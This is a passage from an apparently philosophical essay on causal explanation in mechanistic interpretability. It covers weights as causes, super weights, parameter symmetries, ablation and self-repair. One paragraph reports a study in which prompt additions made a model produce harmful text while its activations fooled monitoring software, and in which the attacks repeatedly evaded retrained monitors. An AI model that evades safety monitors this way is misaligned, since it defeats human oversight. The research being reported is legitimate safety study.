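The geneticist Lewontin (1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, explained why questions like this have no general answer. If two men lay bricks side by side, we can count the bricks each man laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't work out each man's share of the wall by comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks. Likewise, it makes no sense to say how many inches of a person's height come from genes and how many from the environment.

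Choosing a different baseline does not solve the problem. If both factors start at 1, then z = 1, and raising W to 2 and h to 3 increases z by 5. Raising W alone would have added 1, and raising h alone would have added 2. The remaining 2 appears only when both change. The Shapley value from game theory splits this remainder equally, which credits W with 2 and h with 3 in total. But the equal split is a convention, and the numbers change with the baseline.

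Biologists often ask instead what fraction of the differences in height within a population is associated with differences in genes. Lewontin objects that the answer depends on the population. Genetic differences may account for little of the variation because the genes have little effect, or because everyone in the population has the same genes. The statistics cannot distinguish these cases. A trait can also be perfectly heritable in one population and still respond to a simple change in the environment.

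A trained weight is like a gene that everyone carries. Across runs of one network, the weight stays the same, so differences in the input account for all the variation in the output. Across many networks with different weights and the same input, differences in the weights would account for all of it. Concluding from the first comparison that weights are not causes is the mistake Lewontin describes.

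Not everyone fully accepts Lewontin's treatment. *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006) agrees that crediting one factor in a single case is widely thought to make no sense, and that analysis of variance is a poor measure of causal efficacy. But it maintains that one factor may still account for more of the variation in a population. In *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, Taylor (2006) objects that Lewontin's examples blur the distinction between effects and measurable factors, which hides how hard it is to get from one to the other. This step is much easier in a network, where anyone can read both the weight and the activation.

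There is an exception when the effects add up. If z = h + b, where b is a bias, raising b by 1 raises z by 1 for every value of h, so we can state the contribution of a change in h or b without mentioning the other. This is no longer true if a ReLU follows, because the same change in b may not affect the output for some inputs.

Lewontin proposes studying the norm of reaction, a table that gives the outcome for every combination of genotype and environment. For W in the three-path network, the formula z = W·ReLU(x) gives the whole table. We can use it to work out what the weight does on any input, which we couldn't do with a percentage.

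### Triggering and structuring causes

Inputs seem to cause outputs in a way that weights do not, perhaps because the two play different roles in time. The philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes. When a visitor presses a doorbell, the press triggers the ring. The structuring cause is the electrician's work, perhaps years earlier, which made the button ring a bell rather than open a gate.

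In Dretske's sense, the structuring cause of an output is whatever set up the connection between it and the input that triggers it. Strictly, then, training is the structuring cause, although it is natural to give that role to the weights. A weight is like the wire between a button and a bell, and a researcher who zeroes a weight does the same sort of thing as an electrician who rewires the bell.

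The two causes are also answers to different causal questions. Someone may ask why z is 2 at x = 1 rather than 0, as it was on the previous run, when x was −1. The answer is that the input changed. Or they may ask why z is 2 rather than the 0 that another network gives for the same input. Then the answer may be that W is 2 in this network and 0 in the other.

### Causing a behaviour and making it up

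Causes are normally distinct from their effects, and a part is not distinct from its whole, so it would be odd to say that a piano's keys cause the piano. When researchers say that a weight is responsible for a network's ability to double positive numbers, they could be describing a cause of the ability or a part of it.

Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, proposed a test called mutual manipulability. A part belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if changing the part changes the behaviour and producing the behaviour changes what the part is doing. For example, damaging a brain region may impair memory, and giving someone a memory task may raise activity in that region.

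In the three-path network, h1 passes this test. Changing h1 changes the output, and giving the network a positive number to double makes h1 positive. W passes only half of the test, because it stays at 2 whatever the network is doing. If we applied the test literally, no trained weight would be part of the mechanism for anything the network does. That seems wrong, which suggests that Craver's test suits the activities of parts better than their fixed properties.

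Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter raise a general objection to the test. An ideal intervention acts directly on its target and nothing else, but one cannot intervene on a whole without also changing some of the parts it consists of. Eberhardt and Scheines mention "fat-hand" interventions, which act on two variables together, and exclude them from their results. In later work with Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich, Craver revised the account and argued that a component is something that lies causally between a mechanism's input and its output. This definition also fits h1 but not W, because x has no effect on W.

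If z is 4 rather than 0 at x = 2 because W is 2 rather than 0, then W is a cause of an event, since the output comes after the weight and is distinct from it. We might also say that the network computes 2·ReLU(x) because W is 2. But given the architecture and the other weights, having W = 2 is what computing this function consists in, and there is no further process by which the weight brings it about. The definition adopted earlier concerns the first kind of claim, because it is stated in terms of outputs on specified inputs.

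### Mechanistic explanation and its critics

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes the kind of explanation that interpretability researchers are trying to produce. Such an explanation should concern the neural network itself rather than a larger system built around it (model-level), refer to things that really exist in the network (ontic), trace the steps from cause to effect without gaps (causal-mechanistic), and be falsifiable.

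Millière and Buckner contrast causal-mechanistic explanations with nomological ones, which appeal to general laws, as when linguists explain grammar by universal rules. They point out that mechanistic explanations reveal ways of controlling a phenomenon that nomological ones do not. One can change a weight to control a network's output, which suggests that an explanation citing weights is mechanistic, though it might seem nomological if weights were merely part of a law.

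Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves expect the important variables to be features, which researchers have to discover, rather than neurons or parameters. They define an explanation as explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate activations it gives at each layer closely match those of the network on the relevant data. This is stricter than getting the outputs right, but it is not enough for a causal explanation. Consider the proposal that the three-path network computes

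z = h1 + h2

This proposal gives the right values for h1, h2 and z on every input, but its weights are wrong. If we set h1 to 0 at x = 1, it predicts an output of 1, while the network outputs 0. Elsewhere, Ayonrinde and Jaburi do ask for the explanation to match the network's causal structure at each stage. To meet that stronger requirement, an explanation must also get the effect of the weights right.

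Critics doubt that breaking a network into causal components will let anyone predict its behaviour, because many different internal states can produce the same behaviour. They cite Bailey and colleagues (2024), who searched for additions to a prompt that made a model produce harmful text while its activations looked harmless to monitoring software. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, and the monitors caught almost none of them. When the researchers retrained a monitor on the earlier attacks, they found a new attack that evaded it, and they repeated this more than 70 times. The critics also cite McGrath and colleagues' finding that later layers often compensate when a researcher removes an earlier one.

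These results are a serious problem for anyone who identifies a behaviour with one pattern of activations, and for safety measures that rely on recognising that pattern. They do not show that causal claims about components are false. The attacks changed the model's inputs and left its weights alone, so the same weights produced both the ordinary and the disguised activations. Researchers also discovered the compensation by intervening on layers. The critics do show that a causal claim tested on one range of inputs may fail on another, especially when someone chooses inputs to make it fail.

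### Super weights as causes or background conditions

The super weight is a hard case because it clearly passes the interventionist test, yet calling it "the cause of the model's ability to write" sounds like an exaggeration. Similarly, oxygen is in some sense a cause of a fire started by striking a match, but we usually call it a background condition.

James Woodward, a philosopher who did much to develop interventionism, has suggested that part of the difference is specificity. A cause is specific when many different settings of it lead to many different effects. A radio's tuning dial is a specific cause of what we hear, because each position gives a different station. The power switch is much less specific, because it determines only whether we hear anything.

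The published measurements make the super weight look more like a switch. Yu and colleagues found that, averaged over 500 prompts, removing it from Llama-7B made the next token about twice as likely to be "the", five times as likely to be a full stop and ten times as likely to be a comma. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the most likely next token was "the", at 9.0%. The words "summer" and "winter" help to select "cold" from thousands of alternatives, whereas deleting the weight pushes very different prompts towards the same few tokens.

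The damage also extends across several tasks. Accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 73.5% to 0.5%, and accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 94.6% to 39.4%. On a test with two possible answers, where guessing gives 50%, accuracy fell from 70% to 56%. The drops may differ partly because guessing earns more points when there are only a few answers to choose from.

A background condition should be present whatever the input, and Subramanian and colleagues found some evidence of this. They ran 1,000 text samples through OLMo-1B and recorded which weight positions produced the largest activation spikes. Nine positions did so on every sample, and the next most consistent did so on 63%. However, they tested for damage by zeroing only two weights in this model, so it is unclear whether all nine are critical.

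They also found five models in which zeroing two weights had no measurable effect, and concluded that the phenomenon is not universal. But they chose those weights by size, whereas Yu and colleagues find super weights by looking for activation spikes. The result shows that a very large weight can be unimportant, but the five models may still have super weights.

Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 100 largest weights of OLMo-1B, and accuracy on a four-choice science test fell from about 61% to 25%, the level of guessing. Training 4,096 of the largest weights gave 26%, while training 4,096 randomly chosen weights gave 64%, although that comparison used a single seed. This fits the idea that adjusting the most important weights is a poor way to adapt a model to a task. But nearly all the weights in this experiment were simply large ones rather than super weights, since Yu and colleagues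 found no more than six super weights in any model.

A single weight may also be the wrong unit to treat as a cause. Wang et al. (2025), in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, trace unusually large activations to the leading singular vector of a matrix that approximates several of the model's operations together. This vector, the direction in which the matrix stretches its input the most, generally depends on many weights. A similar pattern appears at a larger scale in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks. According to *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025), removing a very small number of these subnetworks severely degrades the output, particularly in mathematical reasoning.

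A parameter is not necessarily a background condition. In the three-path network, every value of W gives a different output for any positive input, so W is a highly specific cause of the output. The super weight seems to be a real but unspecific cause of the model's output. This conclusion is provisional, because in their scaling experiment Yu and colleagues reported average accuracy, which can stay nearly constant while the model's answers change. A better test would record the probabilities of particular words at many settings of the weight, on prompts that call for different words.

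## Different parameters that compute the same function

In the three-path network, the outgoing weight of h1 is 2, but another network can have a 1 there and still give the same output on every input. This raises the question of which causal statements about a weight depend on the function the network computes, and which depend on the particular parameters used to compute it.

Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, define a functional symmetry as a transformation g of the parameters that never changes the output:

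f(x; g·θ) = f(x; θ) for every input x and every parameter setting θ

The simplest example is reordering hidden units. If h1 and h2 are swapped along with their weights, the network computes 3h1 + 2h2 − 3h3, which is still 2·ReLU(x). A layer of ten units has over 3.6 million such orderings. Reordering poses little problem for causal claims because a researcher can track a unit to its new position, but it makes the index 7890 of the "super neuron" in Llama-2-7B only a label.

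### Rescaling a path through a ReLU

For any positive number c, ReLU(cx) = c·ReLU(x). We can therefore multiply a hidden unit's incoming weight by c and divide its outgoing weight by c without changing the output. In the three-path network, the first path has an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 2, or (1, 2) for short. With c = 2, it becomes (2, 1):

h1 = ReLU(2x)
z = h1 + 3h2 − 3h3 = 2·ReLU(x)

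Both versions give z = 2 at x = 1, but they respond differently to some changes in the incoming weight. The gradient in the table is the rate at which z changes with that weight.

| Incoming weight of h1, at x = 1 | Version (1, 2) | Version (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Add 0.1 | z rises by 0.2 | z rises by 0.1 |
| Raise by 10% | z rises by 0.2 | z rises by 0.2 |
| Set to 1 | No change | z falls by 1 |
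| Set to 0 | z falls by 2 | z falls by 2 |
| Gradient | 2 | 1 |
| Weight times gradient | 2 | 2 |

Rescaling is like switching from metres to centimetres. Adding 0.1 to the weight in version (1, 2) has the same effect as adding 0.2 in version (2, 1), so a statement about adding a fixed amount is incomplete unless it specifies the version. Statements about deleting the weight or changing it by a percentage need no conversion, because rescaling doesn't change zero or percentages.

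The same is true of activations. Setting h1 to 1 changes nothing in version (1, 2) and lowers z by 1 in version (2, 1). But patching in the value of h1 from the input x = 2 raises z to 4 in both, because the patched value is 2 in the first version and 4 in the second.

A measure of importance can go wrong if it ignores the fact that different parameters can compute the same function. Some methods remove units whose activations vary little. Over the inputs −1, 1 and 2, the variance of h1 is 2/3 in version (1, 2), the same as for h2 and h3, but 8/3 in version (2, 1). *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) proves that multiplying the variance by the squared outgoing weight removes the discrepancy, and here the result is 8/3 in both versions. Methods that delete the smallest weights have a similar problem. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*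 (2024) reports that, after random rescaling, such a method chose different weights to delete and accuracy dropped sharply. A criterion based on whole paths was unaffected by rescaling and did as well as the smallest-weight method on the original network.

### Rewriting an attention head

For each pair of positions in a text, an attention head computes a score that determines how much information moves between them. The head's query weights produce a vector q at one position, its key weights produce a vector k at the other, and the score is their dot product, q·k. If we multiply q by an invertible matrix Λ and k by the transpose of Λ's inverse, the score stays the same.

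For example, q = (1, 2) and k = (3, 1) give a score of 3 + 2 = 5. If Λ has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), then q becomes (3, 2), k becomes (3, −2), and the score is still 9 − 4 = 5. We can build these multiplications into the query and key weights. This changes both sets of weights but not the outputs.

Even the angles between queries can change. The vectors (1, 2) and (2, −1) are perpendicular, but Λ turns them into (3, 2) and (1, −1), which are not perpendicular. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) concludes that angles measured at this point inside the head are not properties of the model's function. The same rewriting doesn't change activations outside the head, so it gives no reason to distrust angles measured there.

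Many current models allow less freedom because of how they represent word order. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, compare two common methods. Sinusoidal encodings add a position-dependent vector to the input before the head processes it, so any invertible Λ still works. Rotary encodings rotate pairs of entries in q and k by angles that depend on position. This rotation comes between the query and key weights, so Λ and its inverse generally cancel only if Λ just rotates and rescales each pair of entries, which the Λ in the example does not do. For vectors with 128 entries, this reduces the number of free values in Λ from 16,384 to 128. Rotary encodings do not restrict the similar freedom between a head's value and output weights, which determine what information the head moves.

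According to Tran and colleagues, reordering heads and inserting such matrices are the only ways to rewrite an attention layer without changing its function, except at exceptional weight settings. In a head without rotary encodings, the function therefore determines the product of the query and key matrices, but not either matrix alone.

### The rule that explanations should survive rewriting

These cases suggest that if rewriting the parameters changes the explanation but not the function, then the explanation was not about the function. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) calls this requirement implementation invariance and applies it to methods that score how much each input contributed to an output. Two networks that agree on all inputs should get identical scores.

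Yao and colleagues extend the rule to claims about internal activations. They allow the vectors in an explanation to change with the parameters, as q and k did above, but the final statement about them must keep the same truth value.

Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, gives an example of a method that breaks the rule. The method counts how many directions in a set of activations stand out from noise, which it estimates by shuffling each coordinate separately. Rotating the coordinates and adjusting the neighbouring weights to match leaves a language model's function unchanged, but it changes the coordinate values that the method shuffles. In a test that isolated this effect, the count changed for 1,141 of 1,200 retrieved passages.

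The method used the counts to make a yes-or-no judgment about whether a passage contained the evidence needed to answer a question. Across five models, rewriting the parameters changed a median of 26% of these judgments, while repeating the analysis with new random numbers changed none of 1,200. Scores that do not depend on the choice of coordinates stayed the same and separated the passages about equally well, so the method's sensitivity to coordinates had no visible benefit.

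### How equivalent networks can differ

One objection to the rule is that networks that compute the same function can behave differently when someone damages, rounds or retrains them. Rescaling the first path from (1, 2) to (5, 0.4) shows this more clearly than rescaling it to (2, 1), which only swaps the two weights, so the network responds the same way to any change that treats both weights alike.

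| At x = 1 | Version (1, 2) | Version (5, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of h1 | 1 | 5 |
| z after adding 0.1 to the outgoing weight | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| z after rounding both weights to whole numbers | 2 | 0 |
| z after one training step towards z = 3 | 2.52 | 4.54 |

The training step in the last row adjusts only these two weights, with a loss of ½(z − 3)² and a step size of 0.1. One version moves about halfway to the target and the other overshoots it badly.

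Engineers use such differences. *GaugeQuant* (2026) searches equivalent settings of a language model's weights for ones that lose less when rounded to save memory. It does not change the query and key weights, because rotary encodings allow too few alternatives to help much.

Intermediate activations can differ just as widely. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) compares small ReLU networks by which inputs produce similar activations. Some networks with exactly the same function had nearly uncorrelated patterns of similarity, while some with different functions had highly correlated patterns. Much of this variety comes from redundant units that duplicate or cancel one another, as h2 and h3 do.

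Redundant units also limit what deletion can show, as in the predictor with two hidden units. In the three-path network, changing the outgoing weights from 2, 3 and −3 to 0, 2 and 0 leaves the function unchanged, but deleting h1 then has no effect. Rescaling preserves the effect of a deletion, but other changes to the weights can alter it even when they preserve the function.

If we required explanations to hold for every set of parameters that computes the same function, we could make claims only about inputs and outputs, not about any particular weight. That is too strict for researchers who want to know how a network computes its function. For example, "Rounding these weights destroys the first path" is a meaningful causal claim, even though it is true of (5, 0.4) and false of the equivalent weights (1, 2).

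It is more reasonable to require that a causal claim specify which rewritings of the parameters it is meant to hold under. A claim about how much h1 contributes should still hold after rescaling, which only changes the units of measurement, but it need not hold after a rewriting that moves h1's role to h2. A claim about rounding need not hold after either change.

Training may also narrow the range of networks we encounter in practice. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) studied two-layer linear networks, which have no ReLUs, and simulated nonlinear ones. Robustness to noise in the parameters forced the activations to reflect the task, but robustness to noisy inputs and good performance on new data did not. Theiss and colleagues give conditions under which minimizing the sum of the squared weights leaves only one pattern of similarity. The three-path network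 is far from this minimum. Its squared weights add up to 25, while a single path with both weights equal to √2 computes the same function with a total of 4.

### Symmetry as a definition of interpretability

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, argue that existing definitions of interpretability are too informal to test. They propose that a model is interpretable to a given user if it satisfies four symmetries:

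- Inference equivariance: the user can predict the model's outputs. Translating an input into the user's terms and then predicting gives the same answer as running the model and then translating its output.
- Information invariance: the model can replace the input with a much smaller summary that keeps everything relevant to the output.
- Concept-closure invariance: translation preserves meaning. "Black" can become "noir", because the two words apply to the same objects.
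- Structural invariance: the model belongs to a class that the user can reason about. A student who thinks only in linear formulas cannot follow a model that checks whether exactly one of two inputs is 1, but a researcher who can also use piecewise-linear formulas can.

These are not symmetries of the weights. Barbiero and colleagues define a model as the probabilities of its outputs given its inputs, so versions (1, 2) and (2, 1) are the same model by definition. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) similarly defines invariance in terms of inputs, giving the example that |z| is the same for z and −z. We therefore cannot use the proposal to determine which claims about a weight are meaningful, although we may be able to use it to determine when a user can follow what a model computes.

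Joshi and colleagues read the proposal more broadly. On their reading, if two internal descriptions are transformations of each other and lead to the same behaviour, any difference between the resulting explanations comes from the interpreter's choice of description. They regard the proposal as complementary to their own causal approach, but object that it does not explain how violating a symmetry makes an existing method fail in practice.

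Barbiero and colleagues name approaches that violate their conditions, including sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activations as combinations of a few features. But this shows only that these approaches don't fit the definition. Karasan traces a failure from a broken invariance to a wrong count and a changed decision. Joshi and colleagues ask for this kind of link, although Karasan's example concerns rewriting weights.

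They also object that favouring symmetries humans find natural risks a streetlight effect, in which researchers search only where it is easiest to look. Researchers might then overlook structure that affects a model's behaviour but does not match human concepts. Barbiero and colleagues could answer that a model with such structure is not interpretable to the user, and they allow for adding more symmetries later. That answer would protect the definition, but someone who has to predict or repair the model would still need to know about the structure.

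### Degeneracy and descriptions without arbitrary choices

Another approach is to find a description of the network that leaves out the arbitrary choices. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a network degenerate when many parameter settings implement the same function. They compare outputs only on the training data, so they count more settings as equivalent than they would if outputs had to match on every input, as they do under a functional symmetry.

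They identify three sources of degeneracy, and the three-path network has all of them. Its activations are linearly dependent, which means some are weighted sums of the others. The gradients passed back to its hidden units are also linearly dependent, and its ReLUs are positive on exactly the same inputs.

To measure degeneracy, Bushnaq and colleagues define an effective parameter count. In simple cases, this is the number of parameters minus the number of independent ways to vary them without changing the outputs. Small changes to the six weights of the three-path network affect its output only through the sum of incoming weight times outgoing weight over the three paths:

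1·2 + 1·3 + 1·(−3) = 2

The weights can therefore vary in five independent ways that keep this sum at 2, so the effective parameter count is 6 − 5 = 1. If all the training inputs were negative, the output would stay at 0 under any small change to the weights, and the count would be 0. In real networks, redundancy is rarely exact, so researchers must choose how large a difference in outputs to ignore. Bushnaq and colleagues describe this choice as an open problem.

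"Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability" proposes the Interaction Basis, a technique that removes the degeneracy due to linearly dependent activations and gradients. The paper hypothesizes that descriptions of this kind are easier to interpret, partly because fewer of the variables interact. For the three-path network, an ideal description would be h = ReLU(x) and z = 2h. This is the clearest account of the function, but it omits h2, so it cannot be used to predict that deleting h2 at x = 1 lowers z by 3.

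*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) applies the idea to individual inputs. It uses optimisation to find vectors in parameter space whose removal changes the output on some inputs but not on others. The outgoing weight of h1 fits this pattern, since it affects the output only when x is positive.

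## What deleting a parameter shows

The usual way to find out what a weight does is to delete it and check whether some behaviour continues. People call the weight necessary if deleting it stops the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour continues after they delete almost everything else. Both terms leave out details that can reverse the conclusion.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A parameter is necessary for a behaviour on a given input if changing the parameter to a specified replacement value stops the behaviour while specified other things stay fixed. It is sufficient if the behaviour still occurs when the parameter keeps its value and specified other parameters change to their replacement values. A complete claim of either kind specifies the input, the behaviour, the replacement values and what stays fixed.

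Take the claim that the outgoing weight of h1, which is 2, is necessary for the three-path network to output at least 1.

| Input x | Behaviour | New weight | Other weights | New z | Necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z is at least 1 | 0 | Unchanged | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | z is at least 1 | 1 | Unchanged | 1 | No |
| 0.5 | z is at least 1 | 1 | Unchanged | 0.5 | Yes |
| 1 | z is at least 0 | 0 | Unchanged | 0 | No |
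| 1 | z is at least 1 | 0 | Outgoing weight of h3 already at 0 | 3 | No |

Whether this weight is sufficient depends just as much on which other parameters we set to zero. If we set the other two outgoing weights to zero, this weight alone gives z = 2 at x = 1, so it is sufficient for an output of at least 1. But if we also set the incoming weights to zero, h1 and z both become 0.

By these definitions, the super weight in Llama-7B is necessary for the model's normal accuracy, compared with setting it to zero. Yu and colleagues gave no evidence that it is sufficient, since they never deleted the other parameters.

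### Cancellation and redundancy

From here on, deleting a path means setting its outgoing weight to zero. At x = 1, the three-path network outputs 2. Deleting path 2 gives 2 − 3 = −1, and deleting path 3 gives 2 + 3 = 5. Deleting both gives 2, the original output. Each of these paths is therefore necessary for z to equal 2, but the pair is not. A researcher who deleted one path at a time would find that deleting path 2 or path 3 changes the output by 3, while deleting path 1 changes it by only 2. They might conclude that path 1 matters least, even though it computes the whole function by itself.

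Single deletions can also make important paths look useless. Consider a second network with two hidden units, h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(x), and

z = 2h1 + 2h2,

which answers "yes" when z is at least 1 and "no" otherwise. At x = 1, z is 4. Deleting either path leaves z = 2 and the answer is still "yes", but deleting both gives 0 and "no". Neither path is necessary, although each is sufficient and the pair is necessary. At x = 0.3 the verdict changes again, because z is only 1.2. Deleting either path lowers it to 0.6 and flips the answer.

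Testing every combination of deletions would settle such cases, but robustness to all of them is a demanding requirement for any explanation.

### Which path caused the answer

In the redundant network at x = 1, neither path alone was needed for the "yes", but it seems wrong to say that neither caused it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses a forest fire with the same structure. Lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, and either would have been enough to burn the forest down.

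The simplest test of causation is simple counterfactual dependence, which lawyers call the but-for test: whether the outcome would not have occurred without the candidate cause. By this test, neither path caused the "yes", and neither the lightning nor the match caused the fire.

The definition that Halpern developed with Pearl has three conditions. The cause and the effect must both have happened, changing the cause must change the effect under suitable circumstances, and the cause must contain no superfluous parts. Versions of the definition differ over which circumstances are suitable. Roughly, the original 2001 version lets us set other variables to values they did not have, provided the effect would still occur in those circumstances with the cause in place. The modified 2015 version only lets us hold other variables at their actual values.

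Suppose each path can be either kept or deleted. Under the original definition, we can test path 1 with path 2 deleted. The answer, "yes" or "no", then depends on whether path 1 is kept, so path 1 is a cause, and by the same argument so is path 2. Under the modified definition, we can't delete path 2 to test path 1, because path 2 was actually present. The smallest change that flips the answer is deleting both paths, so the pair is the cause and each path is only part of a cause.

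The original and modified definitions can differ in substance as well as wording. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) reports that, if we count parts of causes as causes, the modified definition disagrees with a 2005 update of the original in only three of Halpern's examples. In one of Halpern's cases, a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own. A loads the gun, B does not shoot, and C does. A's loading is a cause of the death under the original definition, because it would have mattered if B had shot and C had not, but it is not a cause under the modified definition. Similarly, if a later unit blocks a weight's signal on this run, the weight could count as a cause under the original definition but not under the modified one.

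The verdict also depends on which values a variable may take. If we can set path 1's outgoing weight to −2, that change alone gives z = −2 + 2 = 0 and flips the answer. The weight then passes the but-for test, and Halpern proves that anything that passes this test is a cause under all the versions.

The Shapley value divides an outcome among the paths instead of identifying which paths caused it. We start with every path deleted, restore the paths one at a time, and record how much each one adds. A path's Shapley value is the average amount it adds over all possible orders. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, whichever path we restore first in the redundant network adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each has a Shapley value of one half. The table applies the same yes-or-no rule to the three-path network at x = 1.

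| Test | Redundant network, either path | Three-path network, path 1 | Three-path network, path 2 | Three-path network, path 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | Not a cause | Cause | Cause | Not a cause |
| Original Halpern–Pearl | Cause | Cause | Cause | Not a cause |
| Modified Halpern–Pearl | Part of a cause | Cause | Cause | Not a cause |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |

Path 3 gets a negative share because restoring it sometimes turns a "yes" into a "no" and never does the reverse. If we divide up z instead of the answer, the shares are 2, 3 and −3.

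An engineer who plans to delete one path and keep the rest needs the but-for answer. Someone who wants to remove a behaviour entirely needs to know which paths to delete together, and the modified definition identifies the smallest such sets. The original definition is more useful for finding every path that could make a difference if the others were different. A Shapley value divides credit fairly, but it doesn't predict the effect of any particular deletion. Path 1 has a share of one half, yet the answer would still be "yes" if it were deleted.

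### Backups that wait their turn

In a well-known philosophical example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. Philosophers call this preemption, and it differs from overdetermination because only one of the two routes actually produces the effect. A small change to the redundant network gives it this structure:

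h1 = ReLU(x)
h2 = ReLU(x − h1)
z = 2h1 + 2h2

At x = 1, h1 is 1, h2 is 0 and z is 2. If we set the incoming weight of h1 to zero, h1 falls to 0, h2 rises to 1, and z is still 2. If we instead zero the weight from h1 to the output, h1 stays at 1, h2 stays at 0, and z falls to 0.

The two deletions measure the direct and total effects of a component. The direct effect is the change in the output when the component changes and every other internal value stays as it was. The total effect is the change in the output when everything downstream can respond. Here, removing h1 has a direct effect of −2 and a total effect of zero. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition counts h1 as a cause of the output because it lets us hold h2 at its actual value of 0.

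McGrath and colleagues found a similar pattern in a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. For each of 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts, then measured the logit, or raw score, of the token that the model had originally ranked highest. On most prompts and at most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that rely on it.

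After they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the token's score than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Some later layers of another kind, which normally push down the leading token's score, also pushed it down less. These responses were strongest in the middle of the network, where they restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23, a straight line relating the removed layer's direct effect to the later compensation explained 92% of the variance. The model showed these backups even though it was trained without dropout, a method of randomly switching off parts of a network during training that earlier researchers had suspected of causing them.

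These are changes to activations, but similar compensation occurs after some changes to weights. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports it in a model whose weights were rounded using deliberately poor settings.

GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, provides a clearer example of backups. In a sentence where Mary and John go to the store and John gives someone a drink, three attention heads help the model choose "Mary" as the recipient. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the score for the correct name normally exceeds the score for the other name by 2.57, and that deleting all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28 because eight other heads compensate. Deleting the three heads and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from deleting each individually.

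They also prove that measurements of individual components in the intact network can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. In the network above, for example, h2 is 0 on every input, so deleting it alone never changes z. Their method therefore measures how much a component's effect grows when the main heads are deleted. For h2 at x = 1, the effect grows from 0 to 2. In GPT-2 Small, this method ranked a true backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The score fell to about 40% when they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the backups respond to the loss of particular heads, not to damage in general. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) similarly finds that compensation in a vision model depended on what the deleted block computed,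 not on the size of the disturbance.

### Whether the network repairs itself

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found that models compensate for the removal of single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, Rushing and Nanda count the missing 0.3 as self-repair. Part of it comes from normalisation, a step in which the model divides its activations by their overall size. Removing a head usually makes the activations smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains gets larger. If the divisor shrinks by 2%, a remaining logit of 10 rises to about 10.2. This part of the effect does not require the network to detect damage and respond to it, although the term "self-repair" suggests that it does.

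On average across many layers, normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough guide. The repair also varied widely, even for the same head. It could be almost nothing on one token and more than the original effect on another, so that removing a useful head improved the prediction.

Another mechanism, partial cancellation, is easy to mistake for a backup. Suppose one component adds 10 to a score and a later component always subtracts 70% of what the first adds, leaving a net contribution of 3. Deleting the first component lowers the score by only 3 because the later component now has nothing to subtract, not because another component has replaced the first.

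Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is what self-repair really is. They gave four language models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried between 53% and 57% of the effect on the verdict. They weakened the signal from these neurons in steps and then reversed it, rather than just deleting the neurons. Of the 81 components they tested, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the signal, whereas a backup that switches on after a loss should do nothing until the signal gets weak enough. Of those 68, 52 worked against the signal. Lines fitted to the responses at three signal strengths predicted the responses at two strengths in between fairly well.

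The causal interpretation of a small total effect depends on why it is small. The effect correctly measures the first component's net contribution if a later component always subtracts part of the signal. But when a dormant backup takes over after the deletion, the effect is small even though the deleted component had been performing the whole function.

The evidence suggests that both backup heads and heads that oppose the signal contribute to self-repair. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that two heads that suppress predicted words account for 39% of the self-repair when the three heads in GPT-2 Small are deleted, and that the backup heads work in a qualitatively different way. Ahmad and colleagues tested ten heads in the same circuit and found that seven, all of which oppose the signal, followed their rule. In the larger models, they studied only one task, at a single point in the text.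 Their claim that self-repair has one explanation seems too strong, though they give good reason not to describe every case as a backup head becoming active.

### Missed causes and ambiguous effects

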